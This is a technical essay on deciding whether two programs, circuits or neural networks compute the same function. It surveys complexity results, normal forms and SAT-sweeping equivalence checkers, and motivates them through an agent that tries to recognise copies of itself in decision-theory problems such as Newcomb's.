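### Unrolling a program into a circuit

If a program has a fixed step limit and observations of a fixed length, it can be replaced by a Boolean circuit, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. The conversion is called unrolling. For example, this program reports whether an odd number of its three input bits are 1 (the symbol `^` means "exactly one of the two is 1"):

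```
def parity(x):
    r = 0
    for i in range(3):
        r = r ^ x[i]
    return r
```

Writing out each pass through the loop, with a new name for `r` each time, gives:

```
r1 = 0  ^ x[0]
r2 = r1 ^ x[1]
r3 = r2 ^ x[2]
```

Each line becomes a few gates. If a program branches, the circuit computes both branches and selects one result. For example, `r = a if c else b` becomes (c AND a) OR (NOT c AND b). If a loop might finish early, the circuit includes the maximum number of passes, and an extra bit switches off any the program doesn't need.

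Trevisan (2014) proves in *Notes for Lecture 3* that polynomial-size circuits can simulate every polynomial-time computation. The usual argument starts with a Turing machine, whose memory is a row of cells. Each step changes only cells near the machine's reading head, so each cell's new content depends on only three old cells. A machine that runs for t steps can use about t cells, so a grid of about t^2 copies of one small circuit reproduces the whole run. A million steps would require about 10^12 copies. Better constructions exist, but unrolling a long computation still produces a very large circuit.

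### Why circuit equivalence is hard

Testing whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. For circuits that are not equivalent, the proof is an observation on which their outputs differ.

For any agent with n-bit observations and at least two actions, and any Boolean formula with n variables, we can build a candidate that acts like the agent except on observations that make the formula true, where it takes a different action. The candidate is a copy exactly if no observation makes the formula true. A fast equivalence test would also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists think no such test exists.

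Confirming a copy therefore seems harder than ruling one out. One observation is enough to show that a candidate isn't a copy, but a true match may have no short proof at all. Brute force always works in principle, and its cost depends mainly on the length of the observation:

| Observation length | Runs of each program | Time at a billion runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
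| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | roughly 585 years |

Eight letters of ordinary text take up 64 bits, so even an agent that reads a single short word is beyond brute force. (SAT solvers, which search for values that make a formula true, often settle much larger cases than brute force can, though not all of them.)

Random testing takes little compute but can't replace the exact test. If a candidate differs from the agent on a single 64-bit observation, a million random trials have about a 5 in 10^14 chance of finding the difference. An opponent who wants to pass for a copy could deliberately choose such a difference.

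Random testing is good at recognising near-copies. If an opponent matches the agent 80 per cent of the time, 1,000 random observations will usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure. The estimate applies only to observations drawn in the same way, and the opponent may behave differently in the situation that matters. But for the partial copies that worried Soares and Fallenstein, measuring the rate of agreement is easier than proving that it is 100 per cent.

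### Adding a stack

Equivalence is also decidable for some machines with unlimited memory. One example is the deterministic pushdown automaton (DPDA), a finite-state machine with a stack that can grow without limit. The machine can add and remove symbols only at the top of the stack.

Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata (DPDAs) is decidable, which settled a famous open problem and won him the Gödel Prize in 2002 (Jančar 2010, *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*). *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar 2018) gives the best known upper bound on the problem's complexity, the class TOWER, which allows running times like 2^(2^(2^…)) where the height of the tower grows with the input. The best known lower bound is that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in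 polynomial time. It might therefore be solvable in a modest amount of time, but no known method guarantees this.

A stack lets an agent keep an unlimited count. For example, an agent could defect whenever its opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated, however long the game lasts. No finite-state machine can do this, because the difference can exceed any fixed number. An agent that keeps only one such count needs only one kind of stack symbol, and equivalence is much easier to check for those machines. The problem is NL-complete, according to *Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs* (2014), so it can be solved in polynomial time. A stack can also keep track of nested calls, so a DPDA can represent a recursive program whose variables take finitely many values.

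A deterministic pushdown automaton can't maintain two independent counts, such as the opponent's cooperations and its own. A machine with two unlimited counters can simulate any program, so equivalence is undecidable for such machines. It is also undecidable for nondeterministic pushdown automata.

Even for DPDAs, a small change to the question can make it undecidable. An algorithm can decide whether a candidate defects after *exactly* the same sequences of observations as the agent, but no algorithm can decide whether it defects *only* after sequences where the agent does too. An algorithm can decide this one-way version for finite-state machines. It records each pair of states it has checked instead of merging groups, and reports a failure only if it reaches a pair where the candidate defects and the agent cooperates.

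### Leaving the basic actions uninterpreted

Kleene algebra with tests (KAT) avoids undecidability by ignoring what a program's basic steps do. It represents a program as an expression built from tests, such as b, and basic actions, such as p. The loop "while b, do p" becomes (bp)\*b̄, which means that p runs zero or more times, with b true before each run and false at the end. Two expressions are equivalent only if they match under every possible meaning of their actions and tests.

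For example, these two programs are equivalent whatever `look` and `act` do:

```
while not done():            if not done():
    look()                       look()
    act()                        act()
                                 while not done():
                                     look()
                                     act()
```

`x = x + 1; x = x + 1` and `x = x + 2` are not equivalent in KAT, because KAT treats each assignment as an unknown action. KAT is therefore a sound but incomplete checker for ordinary equivalence.

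Deciding equivalence in KAT is PSPACE-complete. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Smolka, Foster and colleagues, 2019) restricts the language so that every choice is an "if" and every repetition a "while", and shows that equivalence can then be decided in almost linear time. This bound requires a fixed number of different tests, because comparing two complicated conditions is already as hard as comparing two Boolean formulas. The restriction matters little here, since agents in ordinary programming languages use "if" and "while" anyway.

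Guarded KAT would suit a search for copies that a programmer or compiler has reorganised, for example by moving shared code out of two branches or splitting a loop. The agent may use any arithmetic or memory, because the checker does not analyse what the basic actions do. But both programs have to use the same basic actions, and someone has to specify which actions correspond. Guarded KAT would therefore miss a predictor that reaches the agent's decision by a different calculation, as `agent2()` might.

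### Neural networks

A neural network on a real computer is a finite function. It takes a fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed number of bits, and performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. So it unrolls into a circuit, and its equivalence to another such network is decidable. But even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits and therefore about 10^1888 possible values, which is too many to test one by one.

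Exact equivalence of such networks is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because running both networks on an input quickly shows whether they differ on it. It is coNP-hard because networks can imitate logic gates. Many networks use ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x AND y", and 1 − x computes "NOT x".

Exact equivalence is often too strict for networks. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the order of addition matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that run the same network but add numbers in a different order can produce slightly different outputs, and an exact checker would then report that they aren't copies.

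Researchers have therefore studied approximate equivalence, usually for ReLU networks with exact real-number arithmetic. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in a given region. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so tolerating small differences doesn't make the worst case easier.

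ε-equivalence also doesn't guarantee that two agents act alike. Suppose an agent takes whichever action its network scores highest. If one network gives two actions scores of 0.501 and 0.499 and another gives 0.499 and 0.501, the scores differ by only 0.002, but the agents choose different actions. The choice is certain to match only if the best action leads by at least 2ε.

Top-1 equivalence suits the search for copies better, because it requires both networks to give the highest score to the same option. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding a violation of it is NP-complete, and identifies a flaw in how earlier proofs placed related problems in NP. The hardness proof needs real-valued inputs to behave like true-or-false variables. A network can detect inputs that are nearly Boolean by computing ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1), which, for x between 0 and 1, is positive only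 if x is within ε of 0 or 1.

These results describe the worst case, and a checker might do much better on particular networks. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same ReLUs are switched on, so comparing two networks is easy within any one such region. But 300 ReLUs could have up to 2^300 on-off patterns (about 10^90), each with its own region. Most of these patterns may never occur, and two networks that share most of their weights may differ little in the ones that do. A checker can use both properties if the copy is a slightly altered version of the agent's network, but they help much less if someone trained the copy from scratch to imitate that network.

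## What does reducing programs to normal form decide?

Tests for finite-state machines and circuits work because there are only finitely many states or inputs to compare. Another kind of exact test simplifies each program as far as possible and compares the results. In school algebra, for example, the polynomials (x + 1)² and x(x + 2) + 1 look different, but both multiply out to x² + 2x + 1. An expression that no rule can simplify further is called a normal form.

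Comparing normal forms is a reliable test only if simplification always ends and the result doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Some programming languages guarantee both.

### A language with unique normal forms

The best-known one is the simply typed lambda calculus, which contains only variables, functions and function calls. In its notation, λx. t is the function that takes x and returns t, and `g a` calls g with the argument a. The main rule, β-reduction, replaces a call with the body of the function and puts the argument in place of the parameter. This program takes two steps to finish:

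```
(λf. λx. f (f x)) g a
(λx. g (g x)) a
g (g a)
```

The first step replaces f with g, and the second replaces x with a. Since g and a are unknown symbols, no further reduction is possible, so `g (g a)` is the normal form.

Every variable has a type, and a function accepts only arguments of the right type. This excludes λx. x x, because x would have to accept arguments of its own type. Without types, (λx. x x) (λx. x x) reduces to itself forever, and equivalence is undecidable. The type restriction makes every reduction end, and every order of steps leads to the same normal form. An algorithm can therefore decide whether two programs are equal under the rules by reducing both and checking whether the results match, apart from the names of their parameters.

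A second rule, η-reduction, simplifies `λx. g x` to `g`. With both rules, two simply typed programs have the same normal form exactly when they behave the same inside every surrounding program, according to the history in Scherer (2016), *Deciding equivalence with sums and the empty type*. For example, `g (g a)` and `g a` have different normal forms, and they behave differently if `g` is negation. A search for copies in this language would not miss any, but the language has no general loops or recursion.

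### What normalising costs

The test can take an enormous amount of time. The function from the example, here named `twice`, applies f two times. `twice twice` reduces to a function that applies f four times, `twice twice twice` to one that applies it 16 times, and four copies in a row to one that applies it 65,536 times. With five copies the number is 2^65536, which has 19,729 digits, so nobody could write out the normal form.

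Richard Statman proved in 1979 that this kind of growth is unavoidable, because no elementary algorithm decides whether two simply typed programs have the same normal form. An algorithm is elementary if its running time stays below some tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). Nguyễn (2023), in *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, explains that the problem is complete for TOWER, the class that also gave the best known upper bound for deterministic pushdown automata.

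The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm. In each round, it carries out every call that is visible at the start of the round. This may create new calls, but the functions in them have simpler types. The algorithm therefore finishes within d rounds, where d measures how deeply the most complicated function type is nested. A round turns a program of size s into one of size at most 2^s, so the size after d rounds is at most a tower of d exponentials.

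Most of this difficulty comes from running programs, not from comparing them. Deciding whether a program of Boolean type has the normal form `true` only requires finding its result, and Nguyễn shows that even this is TOWER-hard. The problem remains TOWER-hard for "safe" programs, in which a function can use only certain variables from its surroundings.

The worst case requires functions of high order, where a first-order function takes plain values, a second-order function takes first-order functions, and so on. Evaluating Boolean programs with types up to the fourth order is complete for exponential time, and every two further orders add another exponential. Programmers seldom use functions of such high order. Proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) often need to decide whether two expressions have the same normal form, and researchers have put a lot of work into doing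 this efficiently. Nguyễn also points out that fully reducing both programs is not always the best way to compare them. Statman's bound therefore seems a weak reason to reject normalisation for ordinary code, although an opponent could write a program that triggers the worst case.

### Choosing between alternatives

Agents choose between alternatives, and the natural way to represent this is a sum type, whose values each belong to one of several cases. A Boolean is the simplest example. Sums make equivalence harder to decide because two programs can make the same choice at different points:

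```
f(x if b else y)
f(x) if b else f(y)
```

Both programs give the same result for either value of b, but β-reduction can't simplify them while b is unknown. The η-rule for sums can split a program into one case for each value of b, which makes the two equal. The rule can apply almost anywhere in a program, so it is hard to define a unique normal form.

Neil Ghani published the first decision procedure for sums in 1995. Scherer extends decidability to the empty type, which has no values. Code that needs a value of the empty type can never run, so any two programs in that position count as equal. This lets a checker ignore some differences in unreachable code. Scherer's procedure produces nearly unique forms. The forms of two equivalent programs may differ in the order of independent steps, but a simple check recognises these reorderings. It is not known whether the problem with sums and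 the empty type is still in TOWER.

If an agent's types contain no unknown basic types, it has only finitely many possible observations, and a checker could in principle try them all. But the number grows quickly if the observations are functions. There are 4 functions from Booleans to Booleans, 2^4 = 16 functions from those 4 to Booleans, and 2^16 = 65,536 functions from those 16 to Booleans.

In richer languages, normal forms no longer match behaviour exactly. Scherer notes that side effects, such as changing a stored value, can make the reduction rules wrong. With polymorphism, which lets one function work on many types, the rules remain correct, but they fail to identify some equivalent programs as equivalent.

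### Two ways to add

Gödel's System T shows how a normal-form test can miss a copy even in a language where every program halts. It extends the simply typed lambda calculus with the whole numbers 0, S 0, S (S 0) and so on, where S adds one, and with an operator R for recursion. R has two rules:

```
R a b 0      →  a
R a b (S x)  →  b x (R a b x)
```

Here a is the starting value, and b computes each new value from the previous one. *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2010) notes that every System T program has a unique normal form.

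Addition can use recursion on either argument:

```
add1 = λm. λn. R n (λk. λr. S r) m
add2 = λm. λn. R m (λk. λr. S r) n
```

`add1` starts from n and adds one m times, while `add2` starts from m and adds one n times. With m = 2 and n = 1, `add1` reduces to S (S 1) and `add2` to S 2, and both are 3. The two functions return the same result for every pair of numbers.

But their normal forms are different. The rules for R apply only if its last argument is 0 or S of something. In `add1` that argument is the variable m, and in `add2` it is the variable n, so both programs are already in normal form. Renaming variables can't make them identical, because R's last argument is the first parameter in one program and the second in the other.

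The difference remains even if one argument is known. With m = 0, `add1` reduces to n, but `add2` gets stuck at `R 0 (λk. λr. S r) n`. Proving that this expression equals n for every n requires induction, which the reduction rules don't include.

Suppose an agent adds two prices by recursion on one of them and bids the sum, and a predictor's program adds the same prices by recursion on the other. The predictor's program is a copy of the agent, but a normal-form test wouldn't recognise it, because the test compares whole policies instead of trying individual observations. If both prices were fixed, the test would succeed, because both programs would reduce to the same number.

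Adding a rule that m + n equals n + m would fix this example, but no set of fixes makes the test complete. *The Undecidability of Pattern Matching in Calculi where Primitive Recursive Functions are Representable* (2023) explains that System T can express every primitive recursive function. System T can therefore express both `zero` and Q, the program that returns 0 until some machine M has halted. No algorithm can decide for every M whether these two are equivalent, so extensional equivalence in System T is undecidable. Searching for an observation that exposes a false copy doesn't help either, because the same paper proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether some number makes a System T expression match a given target.

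The preprint *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) gives a more general reason why repairs can't catch every copy. Given any finite set of computable transformations that each turn every program into one computing the same function, an algorithm could apply them repeatedly to the agent's code, in every possible order, and list the resulting copies. If that list always contained every copy, the algorithm could list all the programs that compute a given function. No algorithm can do this, so some copies are always missing from the list.

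### Decidable relations stricter than "same function"

The strictest relation is identical text. It is trivial to check, but adding a space or a comment is enough to break it.

A slightly looser test is whether two pieces of code are identical after renaming variables. This also takes little computation, even for many candidates at once. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) describes a method designed to group all the subexpressions of a program that match in this way, in less than quadratic time. It would find a copy of the agent with new variable names, as long as nobody had changed anything else.

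Having the same normal form is an even looser criterion, because it ignores differences in intermediate names, calls to helper functions and anything else that the reduction rules remove. Some compilers compare normalised program graphs to ignore such differences.

Yiannis Moschovakis defines a different relation in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, which is meant to capture when two programs express the same algorithm. A program in that paper is a set of equations that can call each other and a fixed list of built-in operations, or primitives. For example, suppose the primitives are `iszero`, `succ` (add one) and `pred` (subtract one). Then addition by recursion on the first argument is:

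```
p(m, n) = if iszero(m) then n else succ(p(pred(m), n))
```

To get the program's canonical form, give each nested calculation its own equation:

```
p(m, n)  = if q1(m, n) then n else q2(m, n)
q1(m, n) = iszero(m)
q2(m, n) = succ(q3(m, n))
q3(m, n) = p(q4(m, n), n)
q4(m, n) = pred(m)
```

This takes four steps, one for each nested calculation, and doesn't run any part of the program. Doing the steps in a different order can change only the names and order of the equations.

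Two programs express the same algorithm if their canonical forms have equally many equations and these can be paired so that, after renaming, the two members of each pair always have the same value. The expressions that start the two programs must also match. Two conditionals match only if their text is identical, while two calls to primitives match whenever they always have the same value. If `plus` is a primitive, for example, `plus(m, n)` and `plus(n, m)` are the same algorithm.

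Addition by recursion on the second argument has a canonical form that begins with `p(m, n) = if q1(m, n) then m else q2(m, n)`. Addition by recursion on the first argument returns n in place of m in this conditional, so the two additions are different algorithms by this definition. Swapping the arguments of addition therefore changes the algorithm if the program defines addition by recursion, but not if addition is a primitive.

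Moschovakis proves that this relation is decidable if the primitives operate on an infinite set. The pairings can be tried one by one, and a finite list of identities, which he calls a dictionary, settles all the comparisons between primitives. If `zero` and Q were both primitives, one possible entry would be that they are equal, and no general method can determine whether that is true. Equivalence is therefore decidable partly because whoever writes the dictionary has to answer hard questions about the primitives. A stricter version of equivalence, which requires two programs to match no matter what the primitives mean, doesn't need a dictionary.

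Little is known about how much computation it takes to decide the relation. Deciding it is at least as hard as checking whether two networks are the same apart from their node labels, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for that check.

These relations don't form a single scale from strict to loose, because neither "same normal form" nor "same algorithm" implies the other. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) credits Moschovakis with introducing something like a "spectrum of intensionality", on which some descriptions of a program contain strictly more information about the computation than others, but these two relations can't be ranked in this way. Suppose the agent computes `plus(f(m), f(m))`, and a candidate computes `f(m)` once and uses the result twice. Reduction produces the same normal form for both, but their canonical forms have different numbers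 of equations, so they are different algorithms. Conversely, `plus(m, n)` and `plus(n, m)` are the same algorithm but have different normal forms, provided that `plus` is built in and has no reduction rules of its own.

| Relation | Variables renamed | Value reused instead of recomputed | Arguments of built-in `plus` swapped | Recursion on the other argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | missed | missed | missed | missed |
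| Identical up to renaming | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Same normal form | found | found | missed | missed |
| Same algorithm (Moschovakis) | found | missed | found | missed |
| Same function (undecidable) | found | found | found | found |

Reusing a value is one of the most common compiler optimisations, so an ordinary compiler could turn the agent into a different algorithm under Moschovakis's definition.

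### Is there a correct definition of "same algorithm"?

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) instead defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, each recording the steps of one run.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary idea of two algorithms being the same. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division can follow it.

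They also describe chains of small changes. Quicksort sorts a list by splitting it around a chosen element, the pivot, and one variant uses the median of three elements as the first pivot. Using five or seven elements instead hardly seems to make it a new algorithm. But if the number grows until it covers the whole list, finding the first pivot is almost as hard as sorting. Each version seems to be the same algorithm as the next, but the first and last don't seem to be the same.

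Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness depends on its purpose. Someone who has to run the program cares about its running time, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method cares more about the underlying idea.

Doubrovinski defines a distance between programs that compute the same function. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated transformation needed in a chain that leads from one program to the other, where each transformation must preserve the function of every program, not just those in the chain. This distance could measure how closely a copy resembles the agent, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. But if the function is defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate the distance even roughly, including one that can look up the answer to any halting question.

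### What decision theorists need

In decision theory, the purpose of locating copies is to find everything whose output would change with the agent's. Running time doesn't matter for this, except that a predictor has to finish before it fills the box. If an agent used quicksort to rank its options, a predictor that used any version in the chain would reach the same ranking, so there would be no need to decide where one algorithm ends and another begins.

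Decision theorists have mostly described sameness in terms of outputs too. The examples from Wei Dai, Nesov, and Yudkowsky and Soares all involve programs or machines that compute the same thing, whatever their code or circuits look like. This points to extensional equivalence. The four decidable relations are sound, since programs that satisfy any of them compute the same function, but they are incomplete, so all four could miss an obfuscated copy. They would also always miss a near-copy.

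The word "procedure" might suggest something stricter, and coincidences are the best argument for that. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that returns 1 after long deliberation computes the same function as an unrelated program that consists only of `return 1`. Comparing text or algorithms would separate them. Comparing normal forms wouldn't, because a program without inputs simply reduces to its result. (Normalising the whole world program would in the same way replace every copy in it with a number.)

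Coincidences become rarer as the number of observations grows. If an unrelated program chose at random between two actions for each of 20 observations, it would match the agent on all 20 about one time in a million. But coincidences don't disappear. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a program that searches for counterexamples computes the same function as `zero`. An agent whose code is `zero` could then find that replacing every copy of itself also changes the result of the search, and it seems odd to say that its decision controls a fact about prime numbers.

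Moschovakis's stricter definition would prevent this by separating the search from `zero`. But it also separates the two additions, and it is hard to believe that an agent's choice affects a predictor that adds in one order but not one that adds in the other. In Newcomb's problem, missing a copy costs far more money than a false match, so extensional equivalence seems the better target there, even though it sometimes counts a coincidence as a copy.

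## How do circuit checkers find equivalent points inside a large design?

A predictor with a step limit and observations of a fixed length unrolls into a circuit, so a circuit checker can test whether the predictor computes the agent function. Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, yet chip designers check it routinely. Their software rewrites each circuit many times to make it smaller or faster, and they need to know that the result still does the same thing. To make the final proof easier, the checkers look for matching points inside the two circuits. A search for copies of an agent needs a very similar way to find matching points inside a program.

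### Turning equivalence into a question for a SAT solver

*Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the standard construction for comparing two circuits, called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs. Each pair of corresponding outputs goes into an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when they differ, and an OR gate combines the results. The two circuits are equivalent if the miter's output is 0 for every input.

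A SAT solver then searches for an input that makes the output 1. It works on a list of conditions, and each gate contributes a few of them. For example, c = a AND b becomes three conditions:

- c is 0, or a is 1.
- c is 0, or b is 1.
- a is 0, or b is 0, or c is 1.

One more condition requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole list, those values include an observation on which the circuits differ. If it proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent. Whenever a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a condition that also rules out many other choices, so it doesn't have to try every input.

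Suppose an agent observes two bits, x and y, and takes both boxes only if both bits are 1. If an output of 1 means taking both boxes, the agent's circuit is x AND y. The solver might return x = 0, y = 1 for a miter of this circuit and the unrelated gate x OR y, because the agent outputs 0 on that input and the OR gate outputs 1. If the OR gate is replaced with a predictor that computes NOT(NOT x OR NOT y), the solver finds no input where the outputs differ, so the predictor is a copy.

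### Decision diagrams and multiplication

Before SAT solvers became fast enough, engineers mostly relied on binary decision diagrams. Each is a flowchart that tests one input at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at 0 or 1. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each Boolean function has exactly one such diagram for a given order, if we merge identical parts and remove every test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. For x AND y, the diagram tests x, ends at 0 if x is 0, and otherwise tests y. The predictor has the same diagram. These diagrams are therefore a normal form, and comparing them identifies every equivalent pair, which comparing normal forms in System T does not.

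The drawback of binary decision diagrams is their size. After testing some of the inputs, a diagram needs a separate node for every partial result that could still affect the output. When a circuit adds two numbers, the only such result is the carry, provided the diagram tests the bits of both numbers together from the lowest upwards. If it tests all the bits of one number first, it needs a separate node for each possible value of that number, so its size grows exponentially with the number of bits.

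Bryant later proved that for multiplication, the diagram for the middle bit of the product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order. Multiplication pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other, and about half of these pairs affect the middle bit, a few directly and the others through carries.

SAT solvers are also slow on multipliers. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern solvers can't prove within 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers agree on the middle bit. Multipliers contain long chains of XOR gates, and proving that such a chain can't produce a difference may take exponentially many conditions. A method that efficiently simulates every possible input finishes the same proof in four minutes. But the inputs here total only 32 bits, and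 with 40 bits this method takes about half a day.

### Sweeping a circuit for matching points

Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, describe SAT sweeping as the basis of the state of the art. A sweep works like this:

1. Simulate the circuit on random inputs and record the values at every point.
2. Group points whose values always agreed or were always opposite.
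3. Starting near the inputs, take two points from a group, build a small miter for them and run the SAT solver.
4. If they never differ, merge them, so that everything connected to the second point now uses the first. If they are always opposite, put an inverter in between.
5. If the solver finds a counterexample, simulate the whole circuit on it and split every group whose members it separates.

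The sweep continues until it has dealt with every pair or runs out of time.

Circuit checkers find candidates mostly by simulating the design and grouping points that produce the same values on the same inputs. A circuit with 100,000 points has about five billion pairs, but *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) points out that the solver only has to compare points within the same group. Checkers also work from the inputs towards the outputs and merge equivalent points as they go, which makes later pairs easier to compare because they have more gates in common.

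Suppose a sweep runs on a circuit containing the agent, the predictor, the gate x OR y, and a mirrored copy of the agent that gives 0 for both boxes and 1 for one box. If the random simulation tries only 00 and 11, every point changes value between the two inputs, so the whole circuit starts out as a single group.

The solver first compares x with y and finds that they differ on 01. Simulating 01 leaves x with the agent, the predictor and the mirrored copy, and puts y with x OR y. The solver then compares x with the agent and finds that they differ on 10. Simulating 10 separates x from the agent and y from x OR y. Only the agent, the predictor and the mirrored copy still need proofs, and the solver confirms each match:

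| Point | Value on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: x AND y | 0001 | kept |
| Inside the predictor: NOT x OR NOT y | 1110 | merged with the agent through an inverter |
| Predictor's output | 0001 | merged with the agent |
| Mirrored copy | 1110 | merged with the agent through an inverter |
| Unrelated gate: x OR y | 0111 | not merged |

With only four possible observations, simulating all of them would show which points are equivalent, without a solver. But 64 input bits allow too many inputs to simulate, so simulation can only suggest which pairs to test with a solver.

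Anyone who replaces the copies has to account for the inverters. To suppose that the agent takes both boxes, one has to set the agent to 1 and the mirrored copy to 0, or the payoffs will be wrong.

A real tool wouldn't need the solver for this predictor. Most checkers first convert the circuit to AND gates and inverters, which turns NOT(NOT x OR NOT y) into x AND y. The checker then looks this gate up in a table of existing gates and finds that the circuit already contains an AND gate with the same inputs. Checkers use the solver for matches that this simple rewriting misses.

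Sweeping never merges points that differ, as long as the solver's proofs are correct. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) includes a proof that each merge a sweeper makes preserves the function of every point. But engineers usually limit the time the solver spends on each pair, so a sweep can miss matches.

### How large a circuit can be

Mishchenko and colleagues compared 18 public designs with optimised versions of themselves. The miters had up to 223,480 AND gates, and a checker that combined sweeping with fast local rewriting solved each one in at most 93 seconds on a laptop. A SAT solver alone could not solve 14 of them within half an hour. The comparison somewhat favours the new checker because the researchers sized each problem to take about a minute. The SAT solver alone failed on ten of 16 industrial circuits but was faster than the new checker on five.

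Arithmetic circuits are much harder to check. Chen and colleagues collected 50 miters of equivalent industrial circuits made of adders and multipliers, and gave each method an hour per miter. Their tool, HybridCEC, is a sweeper that uses exhaustive simulation for pairs with many XOR chains and a SAT solver for the rest.

| Method | Miters solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| HybridCEC | 45 |
| SAT solver alone | 26 |
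| ABC, a standard sweeping tool | 25 |
| Decision diagrams alone | 23 |

The largest miter that HybridCEC solved had 15,604 gates, far fewer than the laptop had handled in 2006, so gate count is a poor guide to difficulty. Within a single miter, the SAT solver settled one pair of points with 4,280 gates and 96 inputs in less than a hundredth of a second, but could not settle another pair with 950 gates and 28 inputs in an hour. Exhaustive simulation settled that second pair in three seconds. Running on 64 threads made the tool about 77 times as fast, by a score that penalises unsolved cases.

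A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so agents that run on one would probably be among the hard cases.

HybridCEC also merges a pair of points without a new proof if the pair has the same gate structure as a pair it has already proved equivalent. This would help in a search for copies, because one proof might be enough for a thousand identical predictors in a world program.

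These tests all compare circuits that have a lot in common, though. An optimised circuit usually keeps many of the original's intermediate results, and sweeping depends on finding them. A predictor written from scratch might reach the agent's decision without computing any of the same intermediate results. The sweep would then have nothing to merge before the outputs, and the solver would have to do the whole proof at once. Mishchenko and colleagues list circuits with few or no internal matches as a subject for future work.

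One remedy is to compare the candidate with a more similar reference. *ReVEAL* (2025) does this for optimised multipliers. A neural network predicts which architecture the designers used, and the tool then uses a SAT solver to check whether the design is equivalent to a verified multiplier with that architecture. A wrong prediction can waste time, but it can't produce a false match. An agent could similarly keep several versions of its own decision procedure and compare each candidate with the most similar one.

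Sweeping also works on a single circuit, which is closer to an agent inspecting a world program. Mishchenko and colleagues swept one design with 130,492 gates, unrolled over five time steps. The solver proved 2,632 matches and refuted 3,782 false candidates. They cut the number of refutations to 2,550 by changing one bit of each counterexample at a time and simulating the results, which often showed that other pairs differed too.

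### Circuits with memory

Most chips also contain registers, which store bits from one clock cycle to the next. Two circuits with registers are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Checking this means comparing two finite-state machines described by variables, which is PSPACE-complete. When there are many registers, a checker can't visit every reachable combination of states.

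If each register in one circuit has a known counterpart in the other, a checker can treat the stored bits as extra inputs and test whether matching registers always receive the same next value. Cao and Walker explain that this turns a difficult problem about sequences into an easier one about circuits without memory. But the two circuits may use different names for their registers, so the checker often has to find the counterparts first.

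*Sequential equivalence checking based on structural similarities* (van Eijk, 2000) describes how to prove circuits equivalent without visiting their states, by using matching signals anywhere inside them. Checkers usually establish such matches by induction. The checker guesses the matches from simulation and removes any that fail in the starting state. It then assumes that all the remaining matches hold in one clock cycle, tests whether they still hold in the next, and drops those that don't. It repeats this test with the smaller set until no more matches fail, and those that remain hold in every clock cycle.

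The two versions of tit-for-tat from the earlier example show how this works. The two-state machine needs one register, r, which is 1 if the opponent has just defected. The three-state machine can use two registers, a and b, with ab = 00 for state 1, 01 for state 2 and 10 for state 3. Register a has no counterpart in the smaller machine, but b matches r. Registers b and r both start at 0, and in every state they become 1 if the opponent defects and 0 if it cooperates. Since r and b determine the machines' actions, the machines are equivalent, and the checker doesn't need a match for a.

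Induction can miss a true match because the checker may check states that the machine never enters. The three-state machine never reaches ab = 11, so its designer could choose any next value for b there. Suppose b would become 0 after 11 even if the opponent defected. The checker assumes only that r equals b, so it includes the case where a, b and r are all 1. In that case r and b could differ one cycle later, so the checker drops the match. To keep it, the checker would also have to prove that a and b are never both 1.

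Another approach repeats the circuit once for each time step and compares the result as one large circuit without memory. *FRAIG-BMC* (2025) sweeps during this process because a single sweep beforehand misses some simplifications. But the proof covers only a fixed number of steps, so a predictor that matches the agent for 50 rounds could still differ in the 51st.

### Searching a chip without labels

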